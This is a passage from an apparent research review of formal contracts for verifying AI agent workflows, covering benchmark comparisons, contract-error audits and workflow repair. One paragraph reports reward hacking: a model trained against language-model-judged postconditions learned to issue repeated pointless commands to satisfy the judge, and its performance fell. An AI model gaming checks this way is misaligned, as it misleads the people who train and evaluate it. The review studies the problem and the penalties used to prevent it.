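One benchmark was a set of 50 problems from SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real bug reports from software projects. Each problem would typically take an engineer more than an hour to solve. The other was a random sample of 100 questions from ELAIP-Bench, a multiple-choice test about recent AI papers. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved.

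| Model running the workflow | SWE-Bench, passing | SWE-Bench, failing | ELAIP-Bench, passing | ELAIP-Bench, failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 50.0 | 32.0 | 20.3 |
| GLM-5 | 58.0 | 50.7 | 37.3 | 25.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.3 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 28.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60.0 | 32.7 | 35.7 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 49.3 | 38.0 | 42.0 | 36.7 |
| Average | 58.3 | 43.5 | 36.6 | 27.5 |

Passing workflows scored 14.80 points higher on SWE-Bench (95 percent confidence interval 10.00 to 19.60) and 9.07 points higher on ELAIP-Bench (5.66 to 13.07). The researchers suggest that smaller models benefit more from a good workflow. That holds on SWE-Bench, mostly because of Gemma, but on ELAIP-Bench the two small models gained less on average than the three large ones.

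The intervals come from resampling the results in pairs, probably problem by problem. If so, they account for chance in the choice of problems but not in the choice of workflows, and six workflows are a small sample. If the check had nothing to do with quality, all three passing workflows would still beat all three failing ones one time in 20. Running the same six on five models doesn't help much, because a workflow that happens to be good may be good on every model.

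In a further test, GPT-5.4 generated 40 new workflows for ELAIP-Bench, of which 24 passed. GLM-5 ran three that passed and three that failed. The passing workflows scored 40.7 percent and the failing ones 29.0 percent. This makes luck a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, although the total is still only 18 workflows.

### Cause, or a sign of good design

A workflow that passes the check may simply be better written overall. The passing workflows for SWE-Bench tended to have clearer variables, better retry loops and better-managed context. Some of the check's rules also describe good design directly. Of the 40 workflows for ELAIP-Bench, 21 failed the full check, but only 8 failed when the researchers removed the rules about the whole graph. The other 13 had broken only those rules, one of which requires a single combined judgement of the answer options.

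One such rule is that a workflow must judge the four options independently or all at once. One workflow broke this rule by judging them one by one in a shared conversation, where the judgment of option A could affect the judgment of option B. The bug-fixing workflow had the opposite fault, because its steps did not share a conversation. So whoever writes the rules has to know which arrangement suits the task, and a high score partly reflects that knowledge.

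Repairing the faults raised scores, which is the best evidence that the faults themselves lower performance. When the researchers replaced each isolated `task` in the bug-fixing workflow with a `step` that keeps the conversation, GPT-5.2's score rose from 52 to 62 percent and GLM-5's from 48 to 60 percent. In one ELAIP-Bench workflow, the step that chose the final answer received verdicts on the options but not the reasons behind those verdicts. Passing the reasons on raised GLM-5's score from 22 to 43 percent.

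The two SWE-Bench gains are only five and six problems. Even if the repair broke nothing that had worked before, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in 16. The ELAIP-Bench gain of 21 questions is too large to be explained by chance. But the tests cover only two repaired workflows and have no control in which a model revises the same workflow without the diagnosis.

Even a strong model can't always judge a workflow by reading it. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 to score the main experiment's workflows using similar descriptions and requirements. On SWE-Bench, it gave the passing workflows 2, 0 and 8 and the failing ones 4, 5 and 8. It did better on ELAIP-Bench, where it gave the passing workflows 7, 6 and 2 and the failing ones 3, 2 and 2.

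Other researchers train a small model to predict success from the workflow's graph and the task. *GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances* (2025) proposed this as a low-compute way to guide searches like AFlow's, and *GLOW* (2025) develops it further. A prediction can help a search choose between candidates, but unlike a failed contract, it doesn't identify a missing input that someone could add.

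### Mistakes in the contracts

A language model writes the contracts, so a mistake in one could make a bad workflow pass. The researchers read all 1,460 predicates in the contracts for the 12 workflows from the main experiments. They found 36 errors, or 2.5 percent, and correcting them did not change any verdict.

This is encouraging, but only six of the workflows had passed. Even if those six were a random sample with no false passes, the true rate of false passes could still be as high as 39 percent. Of the 36 errors, 34 were conditions on variables that were too lenient, which makes it easier for a faulty workflow to pass.

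A larger audit found a higher error rate. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had models write contracts for problem-specific workflows. Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed 32,295 of the predicates and judged 8.0 percent wrong, mostly where the natural-language criteria were ambiguous. The audit didn't measure how many verdicts those errors would change.

Wang and colleagues also used the contracts to train models, which exposed another weakness. A model received a reward when a stage of its work met that stage's postconditions, some of which were judged by another language model. If a postcondition requires that the agent tried repeatedly to fix a problem, for example, the agent can satisfy a careless judge by running the same command several times.

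The researchers therefore added penalties for behaviour that ordinary code can detect, such as running the same command three times in a row. In a 30-step training run without these penalties, the model learned to issue pointless commands. It repeated commands 67 percent more often than before training and solved 49.4 percent of SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 56.0 percent with the penalties. A contract that works well as a check can therefore stop working once a system is trained to satisfy it.

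### LeanEvolve: repairing a workflow after a failure

LeanEvolve, the second part of Lean4Agent, is for workflows that pass the contract check but still give a wrong or uncertain answer. It works in three stages:

1. The trace check finds the step that probably caused the failure and the postcondition it broke.
2. A language model uses this diagnosis to rewrite that part of the workflow.
3. The new workflow runs on the same problem.

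Of the 1,460 predicates in the main experiments, code can check 1,302, and a language model has to judge the other 158. One published trace shows why code alone may not be enough. GPT-5.2 tried to fix a bug in the web framework Django, and the "verify" step treated the fix as successful. Lean accepted the step's evidence because the text wasn't empty. A further check rejected it because two tests had failed. LeanEvolve then changed the instructions to make the model trace the whole chain of errors and run the relevant tests, and the next attempt succeeded.

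LeanEvolve raised the share of SWE-Bench problems solved by an average of 7.47 percentage points. This includes gains from a second method, in which a model rewrites the workflow without a formal diagnosis. Without that method, the gain was 5.07 points.

LeanEvolve retried the problems that had just failed, so these gains don't show that the new workflows are better on other problems. It also had feedback from the benchmark's own tests, which an agent normally can't see. The comparison doesn't include a plain retry with the old workflow, which would solve some of the failed problems at the high temperature used in these experiments. If it solved 18 percent of them, it would match LeanEvolve's full gain.

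The ELAIP-Bench experiment is a fairer test of the diagnosis because both methods got another attempt. On 20 questions where the first attempt had failed, editing with the formal diagnosis solved 7 percentage points more than editing without it. The scores suggest that each method made 60 attempts per model, or 300 in total, and solved about 67 with the diagnosis and 46 without it. That gap would be only modest evidence even if the attempts were independent, and it is weaker because they repeat the same few questions.

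Some of the stated averages don't match the individual results. The paper's text gives a rise from 56.93 to 64.40 percent on SWE-Bench, but the five models' scores average 58.27 before LeanEvolve and 65.73 after it. The gain is 7.47 points either way. On ELAIP-Bench, the individual scores give an average gain of 6.80 points instead of the stated 7.00. A misprint in GLM-5's score of 22.33 percent probably explains the difference, because that score isn't possible with 60 attempts. A score of 23.33 percent is possible and would make the average gain exactly 7.00.

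### GraphFlow: keeping model steps outside the proof

*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) also proposes contracts for each step, but it leaves model steps, human decisions and outside services out of the proof. Lean4Agent includes model steps in its reasoning and assumes that they can succeed.

Its "verified core" accepts only diagrams without loops or parallel branches. A proof checker must confirm each workflow's contracts before the workflow enters a shared library. For every edge from step *u* to step *v*, the first step's postcondition has to imply the second step's precondition:

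$$\forall \sigma:\quad \text{Ensures}_u(\sigma) \Rightarrow \text{Requires}_v(\sigma)$$

Here σ is the value of every variable at that moment. If all these proofs succeed and every action satisfies its contract, the workflow will meet its overall postcondition if it finishes. This guarantee is called partial correctness because the proof doesn't establish that the workflow will finish.

The assumption about actions is stronger than LLMExec because each action must always satisfy its contract. That is reasonable for a function that adds two numbers but not for a language model. In the email workflow, `classify` and `draft` use a model, `approve` depends on a person and `send` uses an outside service, so none of the four would be in the proved part, though a calculation of the refund amount could be.

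The edge rule would catch the `polish` fault. The edge from `polish` to `send` fails because the postcondition of `polish` does not imply that a person has approved the new text. Taken literally, though, the rule would also reject a harmless logging step between `approve` and `send` unless its postcondition repeated that the text was approved. The paper's own example would also fail under this reading. It squares two numbers in separate steps and then adds them. The adding step requires both squares, but each edge into it guarantees only one. A practical checker would have to carry earlier facts forward and drop those that a step may have changed.

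GraphFlow can still run workflows that don't qualify for the verified core, including ones with loops, waiting times and model steps. Its runtime records the outcome of each such step in a permanent log and can check contracts where work passes between systems. After a crash, it reads past results from the log, so the reviewer doesn't have to answer again. It also gives completed actions identifiers so that a retry can skip them, which could prevent the duplicate emails that VeriMAP's retries might cause.

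Morris and colleagues have specified the proof-checked part but not yet put it into production. They report a year-long pilot at three clinics in which 8,473 of 8,728 runs (97.08 percent) finished. The pilot used an early version without the proof-checked part, so it provides no evidence about the proofs. A run counted as finished or failed based on a single request to create an order in the clinic's records system, not on the whole course of care.

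The clinics' success rates ranged from 88.9 to 100 percent. Common causes of failure included doctors without permission to place orders in a particular department and duplicated or deleted patient records. No proof about the diagram could have ruled these out. Checking the doctor's permission as a precondition for placing the order might have caught some of these failures, but only during the run.
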